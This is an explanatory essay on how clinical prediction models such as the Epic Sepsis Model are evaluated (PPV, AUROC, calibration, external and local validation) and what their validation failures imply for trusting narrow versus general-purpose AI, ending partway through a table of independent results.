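# What External Validation Failures of Clinical Prediction Models Teach About Trusting Narrow AI

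## How a clinical prediction model works and how it is tested

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's data into a risk score for one defined outcome, using a formula or a model that a computer has learned from past records. The outcome may already be present, such as a malignant tumour, or still to come, such as death within 30 days of a heart attack. Hospitals and family doctors use these scores to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report that there are more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but that very few reach routine care.

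In the vocabulary of artificial intelligence (AI), these are narrow models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on, defines narrow AI as a system designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as playing chess or ranking web search results. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. The distinction depends on the model's range of tasks, not on its size or subject matter. The report classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that kind to many different problems. By that reasoning, a large language model that a company tunes on medical text and sells only to hospitals is still general-purpose.

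Many people think narrow AI systems deserve more trust than general-purpose ones. The main surveys of AI safety leave out narrow systems, so they are little help in judging this. Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes "narrow systems such as self-driving cars." The evidence has to come from fields that have used narrow models for years, such as medicine.

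### From patient data to an alert

Sepsis is a good example because it is common, deadly and easy to miss early on. It occurs when the immune system's extreme response to an infection damages the body's own tissues and organs. The World Health Organization fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) gives estimates of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths, a fifth of all deaths worldwide. No single test can diagnose sepsis, and many hospital patients have one or two of its common signs, such as fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing or confusion, for other reasons.

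Treating sepsis quickly matters, but how much is uncertain. The international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), published by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), recommend giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour when sepsis is probable or definite. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they suggest a rapid investigation, with drugs within three hours if the concern persists. When infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, they suggest withholding the drugs and watching the patient closely. The guideline panel rated the evidence for all these time limits as very low in certainty. It still recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients, and WHO agrees that treatment works best when it starts early.

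A sepsis model takes in what the electronic health record already holds: age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results, existing illnesses. In the simplest kind of model, a logistic regression, the computer multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −3 gives a risk of 4.7%. If an abnormal blood result adds 1 to the total, the risk rises to 11.9%. Software finds the weights that best fit the records of past patients whose outcomes the developers know. Neural networks and other machine-learning methods replace the sum with a far more complex calculation, but still produce a single number for each patient. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that outsiders can sometimes run such a model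 only through the developer's server or as software they cannot inspect.

To alert staff to high-risk patients, the hospital sets a threshold score. When a patient's score reaches it, an alert appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. The best-known product of this type is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US health-record company Epic Systems sells to hospitals. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), a correct alert can bring antibiotics and intravenous fluids sooner, while a false one can lead to needless tests and drugs or an avoidable transfer to intensive care. The review also describes alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts after a long run of false ones.

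Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms, so where to put it is a medical judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a clinician who acts on any risk of 10% or more accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. At a threshold of 5% the limit is nineteen to one, and at 40% it is three to two. A threshold *t* implies that the harm of a false alarm is *t*/(1 − *t*) times the benefit of a correct alert.

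### Sensitivity, specificity and the share of alerts that are correct

With a threshold, every patient falls into one of four groups: sick with an alert, sick without one, well with an alert, or well without one. The common measures are ratios calculated from the number of patients in these groups.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alert fires, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it does not. Both depend on the patient's outcome, which nobody knows yet when the alert fires. The nurse looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of alerts that are correct.

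PPV depends on both the model and how common the outcome is. For example, an alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% would have a lower PPV in a hospital where 2% of admitted patients have sepsis than in one where 8% do.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospital with 2% sepsis | Hospital with 8% sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 80 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 12 | 48 |
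| Missed cases | 8 | 32 |
| Patients without sepsis | 980 | 920 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 98 | 92 |
| All alerts | 110 | 140 |
| PPV | 12/110 = 11% | 48/140 = 34% |

Staff in the first hospital meet about eight false alarms for every correct alert, and staff in the second about two. The software is identical in both buildings and so are its sensitivity and specificity. Only the patients differ. Written as a formula, with *p* for the share of patients who have the outcome:

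PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A gap of this size between hospitals is realistic. Among the hospitals whose data Patel and colleagues gathered for one sepsis alert, the share of admissions with sepsis ranged from about 4% to about 12%. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, PPV rises from 20% to 45% across that range. The example is more favorable than real use in one respect, because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant. They can also change under dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to.

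Whether an alert that is wrong eight times out of nine is useful depends on how many false alarms clinicians would accept to catch one case. Van Calster and colleagues recommend measuring net benefit, which is the number of correct alerts minus the number of false alarms multiplied by the *t*/(1 − *t*) weight above. If clinicians would accept nine false alarms per caught case, the alert in the first hospital scores 12 − 98/9, or about 1 per 1,000 admissions, which is barely better than having no alert. In the second hospital it scores about 38. If staff are busier and would accept only four false alarms per caught case, the score falls to about −12 in the first hospital, which would do better to switch the alert off, and to 25 in the second.

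### AUROC, and how a good one can mislead

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all change when the hospital moves the threshold. Developers usually want one figure that does not depend on the threshold, and they most often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

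In a small example, two patients with sepsis have scores of 30% and 8%, and three patients without it have scores of 12%, 5% and 3%. Matching each patient with sepsis to each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 8% against 12%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so dividing all five scores by 100 would leave it at 0.83. But the sickest patient's stated risk would then be 0.3%, too low to trigger an alert at any sensible threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian tumours, where the same division would steer even women at extreme risk of cancer away from the surgery they need.

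The AUROC can also be high while most alerts are false. The alert in the table, with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, could come from a model with an AUROC of about 0.86, assuming that the scores of sick and well patients form two bell curves of equal width. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might count as high in some fields, and 0.6 in others where prediction is harder. Yet in the hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, 89% of that model's alerts are false. The AUROC would be 0.86 in both hospitals because it does not depend on the share of patients who are sick. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUROC above which a model can be labeled "useful".

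### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome. Researchers check this by plotting predicted against observed risk; a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. They also report summary figures such as the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio below 1 means that the predictions are too high overall. Another figure, the calibration slope, is below 1 when predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

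Calibration can fail while ranking stays intact. Suppose developers built the model at a hospital where 8% of patients have sepsis, and it was well calibrated there. A second hospital, where 2% have sepsis, then installs it. Suppose also that the measurements the model uses are distributed the same way among septic patients at both hospitals, and likewise among patients without sepsis. At the second hospital, the model then overstates every patient's odds of sepsis by the same factor, about 4.3. A patient with a predicted risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, has actual odds of about 1 to 38, or a risk of 2.5%. Clinicians who chose a 10% threshold because they would tolerate nine false alarms per caught case now get about 38 for patients at that threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the standard causes of miscalibration, since a model developed where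 a disease is common tends to overstate risk where it is rarer.

Miscalibration does not always cause harm. Riley and colleagues describe a model whose errors fall among patients at very high risk, whom doctors would treat the same way whether the true risk were 40% or 60%. Accurate predictions matter most near the treatment threshold, where the decision could go either way. Many studies give readers no way to check this. Van Calster and colleagues reported in 2019 that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination (the ranking ability that AUROC measures), and a recent review of heart-surgery risk models, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, finds that calibration is still the measure machine-learning studies most often omit.

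### Internal, temporal and external validation

All of these figures depend on which patients the researchers used to calculate them. A model nearly always looks best on the records used to develop it, because it also fits chance patterns in those records, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Collins and colleagues warn that performance can look excellent in the development data and be much lower in new data, even from the same population.

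The first test is internal validation, in which the developers test the model on patients from the same source, keeping the records used for testing separate from those used to build it. They may divide the records into ten groups, build a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested. A good result is evidence that the model captures patterns that recur in that population, not just the details of individual cases, but it isn't evidence that the model will work at another hospital. Internal validation can also miss poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues explained in 2019 that the average predicted risk will match the average observed risk more or less automatically when both come from the same data, so an internal test could not have revealed the fourfold error in the example above.

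In temporal validation, researchers test the finished model on later patients at the same site. This can reveal calibration drift, a gap between predicted and observed risk that widens as patients and treatments change while the model stays the same. Temporal validation cannot show whether the model would work at another site.

External validation means testing an existing model on patients from a place other than the one where it was developed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) also counts temporal validation as external, but separating the two is more useful when the question is whether a model works in new places. Riley and colleagues add that researchers must apply the model exactly as its developers specified it. If they first refit its weights to the new data, they are testing a different model.

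A good external result is the strongest evidence of the three for a hospital considering a model, but it has limits. One study covers one place at one time. Van Calster and colleagues call it "only a snapshot" because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure and record things differently, and both change over the years. Collins and colleagues accept that good results in varied places make success in the next place more likely, but don't guarantee it. They also suspect that published results make the models look better than they are. Developers have little reason to publish a poor result, journals show little interest in validation studies, and a company that keeps its model secret makes independent testing hard.

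Validation also requires many patients, which is an obstacle particularly for a hospital that wants to run its own test. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. To meet it, a hospital would need the records of 5,000 to 10,000 patients if 2% of admissions have sepsis, or 1,250 to 2,500 if 8% do.

All three kinds of validation test a model's predictions, not its effect on patients' health. An accurate alert may still help nobody, because the doctors had already noticed the problem or could do nothing more. To find out whether an alert saves lives, researchers have to compare care with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

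### What it means for a model to be trustworthy

A model is trustworthy when there is good reason to rely on it for a particular decision, in a particular place, at the present time. This is separate from how much staff or the public trust it, which is what people often mean by trust in AI. If everyone on a ward follows the sepsis alert, the ward may simply have a lot of automation bias, which is the term Bengio and colleagues use for the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

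In that definition, "this model" means the version the hospital runs, since a vendor may change the inputs or the weights and keep the name. The definition includes "this decision" because a score that is good enough to send a nurse to the bedside may be far too weak to justify starting antibiotics. It includes "this place" for the reason shown in the table of two hospitals, and "now" because last year's test used last year's patients, who may differ from current ones.

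The definition is stricter than the usual engineering one. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as a system's consistent performance of its intended function "under the conditions for which it was designed". A sepsis model could meet that standard at the hospitals that supplied its development data and still give bad advice at the hospital that buys it, where the patients, laboratories and record-keeping habits may differ.

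## Three views on whether a narrow model deserves more trust

A hospital that may buy a sepsis alert has to decide how far to rely on it before seeing it work on its own patients. Many people would trust the alert more because it does only one thing. Many medical statisticians would reply that this is little reason for trust, because the same model's reliability can differ between hospitals or change within five years. Some researchers who build large medical models go further and regard narrowness as a weakness. They expect a model trained on a large and varied set of data to have less trouble with a new hospital's records.

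### The case for narrow models

The most detailed recent argument for narrow models is about policing. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that building a narrow model forces its developers to address the questions that safety depends on.

A developer who wants to predict whether a released prisoner will reoffend has to define reoffending, collect past cases with known outcomes, and adjust the model until its predictions come close to those outcomes. An auditor can then calculate the model's error rate on such cases, both overall and for each ethnic group, and compare the results. The auditor can also change one input at a time to see which inputs drive the score, and may discover that the model relies on a quirk of the data. Because the software only produces a score, it is clear what the software does and what the officer is responsible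 for.

Relins and Birks add two points about narrow AI as a whole. Narrow models are slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough that regulators and independent auditors can keep up with them. When several organisations use models for the same task, what researchers learn from one deployment also applies to others. For example, a police force that wants facial recognition can consult years of research on how such systems fail.

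Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose models lack most of these advantages. There are countless good ways to summarise a witness statement, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so there is no single error rate to calculate. To check the summary properly, an officer would have to read the statement, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The model can also produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Relins and Birks therefore recommend that public services choose a narrow tool wherever one is feasible. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers know how to evaluate them for police work.

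Much of this argument, though, depends on the form of the output rather than on how many tasks the model can do. If a hospital asks a large language model only for a sepsis risk between 0% and 100%, the hospital can calculate the AUROC and draw a calibration plot exactly as it would for a logistic regression. Relins and Birks would still class that system as general-purpose, because they think a model's hidden associations and unreliable explanations remain in every product built on it. Their point is fair for explanations but weaker for accuracy, since the hospital could measure accuracy and compare error rates between groups of patients.

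Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, comes to a similar preference from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from machines, people and organisations acting together. Dobbe borrows that field's idea of a "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of materials in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions, and patches for the faults in those functions, until nobody fully understands what the program should do or should never do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case and thinks simpler models will often be the better choice where lives are at stake.

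A narrow model is not always simple, however. A logistic regression with ten inputs is both, but a neural network that detects one disease in chest X-rays is narrow, and nobody can follow its calculation from start to finish. Dobbe also warns that outsourcing software puts distance between the programmers and the people who know the work. A hospital outsources software in this way when it buys a sepsis alert from a vendor.

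Dobbe argues that no model is safe by itself. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but this rarely endangers a flight, because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A very accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if its owner wants to persecute people. On this view, a narrow model is easier to make safe, but its safety depends on the ward, the staff and the procedures around it.

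The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, described in Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path* as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, made a more general case for specialised tools in The New York Times in 2025. In the passages he quotes in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he argues that large language models have always been prone to errors and invented facts, and that the industry should concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems", including tools for medicine. His good examples are the driverless-car company Waymo and the laboratory Google DeepMind. They show that a specialised system can be excellent, but they are little evidence of how good such systems usually are, because an author looking for good examples will pick the best ones, and both companies had far more money and expertise than a typical developer of a hospital risk score.

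Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worries instead that people will lose control of AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy (the ability to act without human direction). He proposes that developers stop short of that combination and build "Tool AI". The Go-playing program AlphaGo is one of his safer examples, since it is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI because it also includes general systems that only answer questions.

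Aguirre adds that a tool is not safe merely because it is a tool. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, since both can kill but only the tiger might decide to. He also argues that developers of systems with some autonomy should give a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. A sepsis alert is far less autonomous than the systems he has in mind, but the same test suits it well, because its vendor usually has a number and the hospital needs to know whether there is good reason to believe it.

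Companies that sell specialised AI to hospitals make the case for narrow models too, and they have an obvious interest in it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

These authors all prefer narrow models, but their claims differ. One is that a narrow model will not pursue aims of its own, another is that people can check it more easily, and the third is that it is more accurate in its domain. Each could be true while the others are false, and medicine offers much more evidence about some than others.

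The record of clinical prediction models provides almost no evidence about whether narrow models pursue aims of their own. A sepsis model only calculates a number when a patient's record changes, so a wrong number is a mistake rather than a sign of a hidden purpose. Its successes are equally uninformative, since nobody expected a risk score to resist its operators. Someone who prefers narrow AI because they fear losing control of more general systems can accept everything in the medical literature and keep that preference. They would only have to stop assuming that if a model won't turn against us, its predictions are reliable.

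Medicine is a good place to test the claim about checking, because outcomes are often clear, hospitals record them anyway, and statisticians have well-established methods for comparing them with predictions. But a model that can be checked in principle may not have been checked by anyone independent, perhaps because the vendor keeps it secret, and an error rate doesn't help patients until somebody calculates it. Even when somebody has checked a model thoroughly at one hospital, the result may not apply at the next. Relins and Birks's argument requires both that models are checked and that the results apply elsewhere, because they expect an organisation to benefit from what others have already learned about the same kind of tool.

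If a narrow model does badly at a new hospital, that shows that being narrow was not enough to make it accurate there. It does not show that a general-purpose model would have done better, and it might have done worse. To find out, researchers would have to test both models on the same patients, predicting the same outcome at the same point in their care. Most studies of clinical prediction models test only the narrow model, so they can show how much trust it deserves but not whether it deserves more than a general-purpose model.

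### Trust at one place and time

In their 2023 paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster and colleagues argue for the title's claim from three premises. Each describes something that a model's developers cannot keep constant.

The first premise is that patients differ between hospitals, even when the hospitals use the same inclusion criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at the specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the others. As the earlier example of two hospitals showed, a difference like that changes both calibration and PPV. The spread of risk matters as well as the average. Suppose a model correctly divides one hospital's patients into two equal groups, with risks of 2% and 30%, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. At a second hospital, it correctly divides the patients into equal groups with risks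 of 10% and 20%, and its AUROC is only 0.60. The predicted risks are accurate at both hospitals, but the AUROC is lower at the second because its patients are more alike and so harder to tell apart.

A lower AUROC when a model is validated at a new hospital might mean that the model has learned something false, or only that the hospital's patients are more alike. Either way, the model's scores are less useful to a doctor who has to choose whom to treat.

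The second premise is that hospitals measure things differently. They buy scanners and laboratory kits from different manufacturers, take readings at different times, and order tests for different reasons. Some inputs also depend on a doctor's judgment. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, includes an item on whether another diagnosis is less likely, and doctors agree only moderately about it. Even the record of a simple fact can depend on who asks the patient. In one study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the recorded use of hormonal therapy varied from about 0% to 20% between clinicians. A later survey found that the clinicians differed in how thoroughly they had asked about it and in what they counted as hormonal therapy.

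More careful measurement can make predictions worse, according to Van Calster and colleagues. A model trained on rough measurements has weights that suit them, and those weights may be wrong at a hospital with a stricter measurement protocol.

What counts as the outcome can also vary, which complicates the case for narrow models. Relins and Birks say that with narrow AI, developers settle the meaning of a correct answer in advance, when they define the task. That is true of death within 30 days but less true of many diagnoses. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52 of them. A developer can still calculate an exact error rate against one radiologist's labels or a majority vote, but a hospital whose radiologists use a different threshold for pneumonia would calculate a different rate.

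The third premise is that patients, treatments and record-keeping change over the years. Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, though developers seldom state it. A successful model can also cause such changes. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients, the prediction leads their doctors to treat them early, and ten of the thirty who would have died survive. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will find 20 deaths instead of the predicted 30. The model will look badly calibrated because it helped doctors save patients, and nobody can observe how many would have died without it.

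Because of these premises, Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study a snapshot. The term "validated" obscures this. Collins and colleagues complain that readers may mistake the word for a sign of approval for clinical use, even though many models that have had some form of validation perform poorly. *From bedside to bench* also holds that no tool can ever be "fully validated".

Taken literally, this would be true of almost anything. No test of a drug or an aircraft covers next year's conditions either, and people reasonably rely on both. Van Calster and colleagues would still find consistently good results from tens of varied locations reassuring, but they want researchers to report how much a model's performance varies as well as its average. For one covid-19 model, results from 24 groups of patients in 16 countries implied that a new site could expect anywhere from 0.23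 to 1.89 deaths for each death the model predicted. A hospital that saw only the average, 0.65, would have little idea how far its own ratio might be from that figure.

The disagreement with Relins and Birks is partly one of degree. Both sides think that results from one place are some evidence of how a model will perform in the next. They differ on how strong that evidence is, which depends on the model and the task. A model that reads a standardised laboratory test may work well in a new place, while one that uses the times at which nurses order tests probably will not.

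### Local testing in place of external validation

If a model's performance depends on where it is used, one response is to stop asking whether it works in general. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep repeating the test while the model is in use.

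The hospital would first run the model on its past records. Then it would run the model in silent mode, scoring current patients without showing staff the scores, and compare the scores with what happened. It could use the data from this period to adjust the model before switching on the alerts, and it would keep testing and updating the model afterward. The approach comes from the software industry, where companies routinely monitor and retrain the models they use.

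Youssef and colleagues have another reason for giving up on universal models. Many hospital models use operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's condition. A model that predicts readmission, for instance, might depend on local discharge practice. They say that if such a model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should ask how that was possible, because the hospitals have very different patients, treatment protocols and ways of collecting data. They think a model that fails to transfer is not necessarily defective, since it may be good in one hospital precisely because it fits that hospital.

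They also point out that staff in different places respond differently to the same score. One team may treat an alert as an order, while another may ignore it. Researchers cannot predict this from a study done elsewhere, but they can include it in a local study, along with costs and disruption to the ward's routine.

This is a more radical proposal than the one from Van Calster and colleagues, who also recommend a local test before use but want many more external validations as well. Both are useful because a hospital that has chosen a product needs to know how it performs on its own wards, while one that is still choosing has to rely on results from elsewhere or install several products to compare them. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to learn much from their own records. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*,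 a review of models for lung problems around the time of surgery, takes a middle position. It recommends local and silent testing for a model that one institution will use, and external validation for a model meant for use at other institutions.

### Objections to predicting individual futures at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger criticism of narrow models. It examines systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. Its main example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and concluded that the same flaws recur across such systems.

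The Digital Government Hub lists several of these flaws. The model may predict something other than what the decision-maker cares about, such as arrest instead of crime. The people it scores may differ from those in its data. Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Errors may affect some groups more than others. People may have no way to contest a decision, and some may learn to manipulate their scores.

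Only one of these flaws, the difference between the people in the data and the people the model judges, concerns moving a model to a new place. The others can occur where the developers built it, so local testing would not always remove them. If an outcome depends mostly on events that have not happened yet, retraining on local records will not make it predictable. Wang and colleagues argue that these systems fail "on their own terms", because the flaws undermine the accuracy and fairness that developers cite as reasons to use them. They would presume every such system illegitimate unless its developer shows otherwise.

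Clinical prediction models are similar in that they are narrow, many of them predict individual futures, and developers promote them for their accuracy. But a sepsis alert usually prompts a nurse or doctor to look at a patient, and does not decide the patient's treatment. There is also less reason to manipulate the score, because the patient and the hospital want the same thing, which is often untrue of a defendant and a court. The objection about the target applies best. A hospital wants to know which patients would benefit from earlier treatment, but a sepsis model predicts which patients will develop sepsis.

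### The case for breadth

Researchers who build medical foundation models tend to see differences between hospitals as a problem of training data, while the people discussed so far treat them as a problem for testing. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In medicine, that data might include health records, scans, laboratory results and published research.

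The argument for broadly trained models starts from the same facts as the argument for local testing. A model trained at one hospital cannot learn which patterns are peculiar to that hospital. If staff use one scanner for the sickest patients, the traces it leaves in the images will look like a sign of disease. That pattern no longer predicts disease once the training data include images from a hundred hospitals that use their scanners differently, so training should favour signs that hold more widely. Learning many tasks may also help, because a shortcut that predicts one outcome is unlikely to predict all of them. A model that already represents a wide range of medical knowledge may need fewer local cases to adjust to a new site.

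People who hold other views accept parts of this. Aguirre, who favours tools, accepts that specialised systems may be weak in unusual cases because they are narrow. Van Calster and colleagues advise developers to use data from several locations from the start. LeCun (2026), a pioneer of neural networks, says the protein models that work well at present are specialised, but reports a hope that future models will be more generic and make a wider range of predictions. These labels are also hard to apply to protein models, since Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose.

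"Breadth" here can mean varied training data or a wide range of tasks. A sepsis model trained on records from a hundred hospitals has broad data but is still narrow, because it does one task. A large language model can do thousands of tasks, but it may have learned mostly from text and seen few of the hour-by-hour measurements that a sepsis alert depends on. If varied data is what protects a model, developers could get the benefit by building better narrow models. The case for general-purpose models depends on the stronger claim that learning many tasks adds something, or that only general-purpose developers can assemble enough data.

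Even a model trained on data from every kind of hospital needs information about which kind it is being used in. In the earlier example, 2% of admissions at one hospital and 8% at the other have sepsis. A model trained on both, with no information about which hospital a patient is in, may give risks that are too high at the first and too low at the second. Van Calster and colleagues suggest including the type of hospital as an input, which is possible for a narrow model too. A general-purpose model might pick up the same information from the notes or from a few local examples, but somebody would have to test whether it does. Past data also can't include treatments and diseases that first appear in future years.

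### The questions that divide the views

Most of the dispute comes down to five questions that researchers can investigate with hospital data.

1. Do the figures that vendors report hold up when independent researchers test the same model? If narrow models are as easy to check as Relins and Birks believe, the two sets of figures should be close, or else the gap should come to light before many hospitals rely on the model. A large gap that lasts for years would mean that being checkable had not protected patients.

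2. Why does a model's accuracy change from one hospital to another? Differences in how common the disease is would call for a fairly simple correction. If the model has learned one hospital's habits, the problem is deeper, and it would strengthen the argument for more varied training data as well as the argument for local testing.

3. How long does a model stay accurate in the place where it worked? A narrow model that needs little attention after a good first test would deserve a kind of lasting trust that Van Calster and colleagues think no model can have. The speed of decline matters here, and so does whether ranking or calibration fails first.

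4. Can a hospital fix these problems by tuning and testing the model itself? Youssef and colleagues need the answer to be yes, and at a cost that ordinary hospitals can afford. If only large teaching hospitals can do the work, trust at one place and time will be out of reach for most places.

5. Do general-purpose models do any better on the same patients and the same task? This is the only one of the five that compares the two kinds of model directly. Supporters of narrow models could lose on all the other questions and still be right that the alternative is worse, while supporters of breadth have to show an advantage over a good narrow model that also learned from many hospitals.

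## Vendor-reported and independent performance

When a hospital considers buying a prediction model, the first accuracy figure it sees usually comes from the vendor. Epic told customers that version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model by 2021, when a University of Michigan team published a large independent test of it.

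### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Version 1 is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The data covered 2013 to 2015 and came from three health systems, none of them Michigan's.

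Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUROC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's figure.

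The researchers set the alert to fire at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and PPV 12%. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missed 1,709, and flagged about 6,100 patients without sepsis. By the net-benefit measure, this alert is better than none only if clinicians will accept more than seven false alarms for each case caught.

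Doctors had already recognized many of the sepsis cases that Epic's model caught. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. The model would have triggered alerts for about 38 patients for each of those 183. Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

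### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said they had left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching on the alert.

A higher threshold would indeed have produced fewer false alarms, but the model, which already missed two thirds of the cases, would have missed even more. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.63 because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

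Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers cited the same 183 patients to show how little the model added. Whether 183 is a lot depends on how much staff time and needless treatment the other alerts lead to, which the study did not measure.

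Epic's best evidence came from Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina. Cull and colleagues (2023) reported an AUROC of 0.83 there, at the top of Epic's range, and 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alert went live. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn that this comparison could easily be biased. The Prisma study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases. That would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment had not improved.

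### The dispute over when sepsis begins

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure to how Epic defined sepsis. He says Epic counted every case that a hospital had billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team instead identified sepsis from signs recorded during the stay, using criteria based on those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

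Singh says Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides define the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He objects that Epic built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, whereas a hospital wants help with the cases clinicians miss.

This fits the result from Prisma, where researchers also used billing codes and got a figure within Epic's range. But two hospitals are too few to settle the matter, since their patients and staff also differed.

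### Independent results for seven Epic models

Patel and colleagues looked for every external validation of Epic's prediction models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies, with more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. For each model with at least two studies, they calculated a pooled AUROC, a weighted average of the separate results. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how uncertain each figure is.

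| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC | Studies | Patients or stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 7 | 542,983 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 3 | 922,754 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 5 | 145,595 |
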